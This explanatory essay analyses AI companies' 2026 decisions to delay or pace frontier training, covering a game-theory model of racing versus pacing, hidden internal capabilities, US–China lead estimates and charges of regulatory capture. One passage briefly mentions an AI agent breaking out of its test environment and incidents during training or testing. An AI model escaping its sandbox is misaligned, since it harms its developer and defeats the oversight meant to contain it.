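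Amodei announced the November decisions in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said the delay would continue if he was not satisfied with safety progress by then (Associated Press, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, via WPXI). The company also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei did not call any of this a pause in AI development. He considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

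OpenAI came closest to naming its rivals. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman complained in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that they were making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers held to comparable standards. They gave the September pause as an example and said it had really hurt the company's competitive position. They argued that shared standards would spare a careful company that harm. OpenAI had paused even though, by the logic of restraint, its uncertainty about rivals was a reason to keep going.

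Pausing beside rivals who cannot be checked is easier to explain if the danger comes from a company's own model. An agent that breaks out of its test environment can harm its developer whether or not competitors are careful, so stopping to fix it makes sense even if a rival never stops. Such pauses give little evidence of whether a company would hold back a model solely because the whole field was moving too fast, even though it considered the model safe.

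### When companies slow down without a government

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when competing companies would restrain their own AI work out of self-interest. They model two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, between those limits. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

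Each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. The outcome depends on the risk, λ, that the firms run by racing:

- If λ is less than (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is more than (1 − g)α, pacing can last but a permanent race cannot.

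In the full model, the risk may rise as AI gets further ahead of safety. In that case, λ is the constant risk that would make racing worth as much as it is under the rising risk.

An invented example shows where the limits come from. Let α be 0.4 a year, β 0.2, and g a half. If both firms race, their profits grow at 0.2 a year, and if both keep pace with safety, at 0.1. Pacing together therefore costs each firm 0.1 a year in growth, and is worth it if the risk of disaster is higher than that. A firm that slows while its rival races gives up 0.2 a year, so it needs a higher risk to justify slowing alone. With future profits discounted at 0.3 a year, the payoffs in multiples of current annual profit are:

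| Rate of disaster risk per year when racing | Both pace | Both race | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 6.7 | They race |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Either |
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 2.9 | They can pace, and a permanent race breaks down |

At a risk of 0.15, both firms would do better by pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm threatens to race forever after any departure from pacing, pacing can last as long as both prefer it to a race. Faster safety research, a higher risk and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain.

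### Why a leader may wait

In this model, the risk depends on the most capable AI that exists, so when one firm is ahead, only that firm's speed affects the risk. A trailing firm that pauses makes nobody safer. In the pacing equilibrium, the trailing firm races until it catches up, while the leader may slow down or stop to let it.

The leader gives up its advantage because, once the firms are level, each has the same stake in avoiding disaster and they can keep to the speed of safety research together. If the leader is only a little above the safe level, it pauses, sometimes after a short final sprint, until safety research or its rival catches up. If safety research is far behind, the leader races on because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continuing risk. Amodei's November delay also depends on safety progress, but not on whether a rival has caught up.

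In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead is exactly at the safe level. Racing straight away is worth 0.345 times its current rate of profit. If it slows until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, it gets 0.340. By the same arithmetic, it gets 0.370 if the rival paces once level. The leader should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17 per cent chance that the rival will pace, provided it can see at once what the rival does and race again if necessary. It loses little if it is wrong, because its lead was small, but a leader with more to lose would need to be more confident.

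The example also shows how a leader could misread its rival. A follower would speed ahead during the leader's pause in the cooperative outcome too, so its speed is no evidence that it will refuse to pace later. The leader will have lost its lead by the time it finds out whether the follower will pace.

### Capabilities that nobody outside can see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm knows what the other can do, but in practice developers use models internally for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay, L, between building a capability and deploying it, and assume that rivals learn of the capability only when it is deployed. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone can respond. If the delay is six months and g is a half, that lead equals three months of full-speed work.

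Firms can then pace only if the delay in seeing each other's work stays within a certain limit, unless the risk is so high that they would pace whatever the delay. In the invented example, the limit is about three years when the risk is 0.15 a year, but only six months when it is 0.11. Firms that are barely better off pacing need to see each other's work almost as it happens. Delays at real companies are long enough to matter in such a case. Amodei has written that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

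Holding back a finished model for safety testing makes a pacing agreement harder to sustain, because rivals go longer without seeing what the company has. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten that delay by reporting on internal progress. OpenAI has taken a smaller step by publishing its models' progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Rivals can learn something from those figures, but OpenAI produces them itself.

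The model treats secrecy as less dangerous than recent events suggest. It assumes that a hidden AI system endangers nobody until its release, but several of the 2026 incidents happened during training or testing. It also assumes that deployment reveals the truth about a rival, without false alarms. If an evaluator can make mistakes, threatening to race forever is a poor rule, for the same reason that a supplier should not end fuel deliveries permanently after one alarm. The real value of λ is also unknown, and people who think the risk is low will expect companies to race and see little point in stopping them.

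### What a slowdown would cost

American developers also compete with Chinese companies, which are unlikely to have embedded evaluators soon. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the American frontier, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had no American work to follow.

The shorter figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research group that compares models by their public release dates and finds an average gap of about seven months. For the longer one, ChinaTalk relies on the Institute for Progress, which estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on the past relationship between computing power and capability, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The six and a half months that the institute attributes to copying would be about half of that lead.

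ChinaTalk thinks following the leader is worth somewhat more than this, because Chinese developers can do more than copy. They can also buy training data and practice environments months later at a fraction of the price, and use methods that American companies have already shown to work. Release dates may also understate the American lead, by about two months in ChinaTalk's view, because American companies hold their best models back for longer.

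The cost of a slowdown then depends on what slows:

- **Slower development.** Companies use less computing power, or limit the use of AI in AI research. American progress itself slows, which ChinaTalk expects to cost a substantial part of the lead but probably not all of it.
- **Delayed release.** Companies keep building but test finished models for longer before releasing them. Chinese developers have to wait for new models to learn from, so the real gap probably holds and may even widen.

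If American companies held every model for an extra six months and Chinese developers, who learn from released models, fell back by the same amount, released American models would still be about seven months ahead and internal models about 13. A much longer delay would work less well. Once Chinese developers were 13 or 14 months behind the internal models, their own research would keep them from falling further, and each extra month of delay would shorten the lead among released models by a month.

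These figures are rough. The one for copying rests on little evidence, and the past relationship between computing power and capability may not hold if AI starts to do most AI research. Some following would also continue during a release delay, because ideas leak through departing staff, conversations and theft. Chinese developers seem to have followed most closely in coding, which is also the field that matters most for building better AI.

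David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, opposes a pause. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," he said of China, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. President Trump has also urged companies to keep going so that the United States stays ahead.

The warning is sound for an open-ended halt, because a follower's own research eventually closes the gap, as it does in Gan's model. It is much weaker for a six-week delay. Even if Chinese developers lost no speed during Anthropic's delay, a seven-month lead would shrink to about five and a half months. Anthropic could lose more ground to American rivals, and a company that pauses alone mostly risks losing its place to them. Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

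A six-week delay also sacrifices more progress than it used to. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay forgoes as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier. Amodei regards the acceleration as a reason to slow down, but it also increases the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

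### Sincerity, marketing or a way to bind competitors

People have offered three explanations for Anthropic's delay: the company means what it says, it is advertising, or it wants rules that will hold back its competitors. A single decision can serve all three purposes.

Tech Trenches, a critic's blog, argues that the delay was advertising. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. The company kept releasing products in the meantime, including new versions of its top models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Before the essay appeared, the share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed that Anthropic was postponing the training of a new model by more than a month. The shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay.

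The prospectus is good evidence that Anthropic really did delay something, because a false statement in one can bring legal penalties. It listed the delay among the risks to investors, which makes it less likely that the delay was meant as publicity. The share price is weaker evidence than it seems, because investors had known about the delay for a month and an index provider was adding the stock that day, which obliged some funds to buy. If Anthropic lost nothing by the delay, it was a weak signal of sincerity, and outsiders can't measure the loss. The earlier four-month wait with Mythos is stronger evidence. Amodei wrote that the company probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting, although he was defending it at the time.

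Sacks favours the third explanation. When Amodei and Altman called for pacing in September, he told them to go ahead. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that if the companies did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. He opposed the requests that accompanied their call. He wrote that companies should not ask for relief from antitrust law to "form a cartel", or for an approval process to replace product liability. If they insisted on their own regulatory framework, he argued, it would show that they had been seeking regulatory capture, meaning control of the rules that are supposed to restrain them. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents his post as a test of whether the companies were serious.

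Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) develops the charge. It argues that audits burden small companies most because they cost about the same for a company of any size. It also cites American airlines, which once benefited from a regulator that approved no new major carrier in 40 years. The column says that Amodei's September essay did not mention liability, and it questions the independence of METR, the evaluator he named, because Anthropic's investors also fund AI safety organisations.

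Part of this has been resolved, since OpenAI and Anthropic both held work back that autumn without an antitrust waiver or a new law, as Sacks had told them to. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei had said in August that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the largest developers and favour smaller ones, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training budget. In a passage of his November essay quoted by Mowshowitz, he also wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. But his essay does not determine what ends up in a bill, and none of this would help a large competitor such as Meta, which is too big for the exemptions.

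The objection to METR is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic chose METR and can decide how much it sees. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace is some evidence of independence, since it was unflattering to a company calling for a slowdown. But rivals who suspect the evaluator will discount its reports, and the hidden delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model will be as long as before. They would more readily believe a government body or a panel they had helped choose.

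A company's wish to bind its competitors does not reveal its motive. At the middle level of risk in the model, a sincere company would pace only if it expected its rivals to do the same, so it would ask for rules that applied to them. A company hoping to shut out competitors would ask for rules too. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, but proposes that Congress require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A sincere company might choose that gap because a long wait is dangerous if rivals do not wait too, and a cynical one might choose it because a short wait delays its research very little.

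Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune, asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions. A company could move toward this without waiting for Congress by publishing the date of a planned training run, stating what safety result would allow it to begin, and letting an evaluator confirm when it starts. It could also say what evidence about a rival would make it resume early. Anthropic's January condition is its own satisfaction with progress, which nobody else can check. The company has not said what it would do if a competitor used the six weeks to overtake it.
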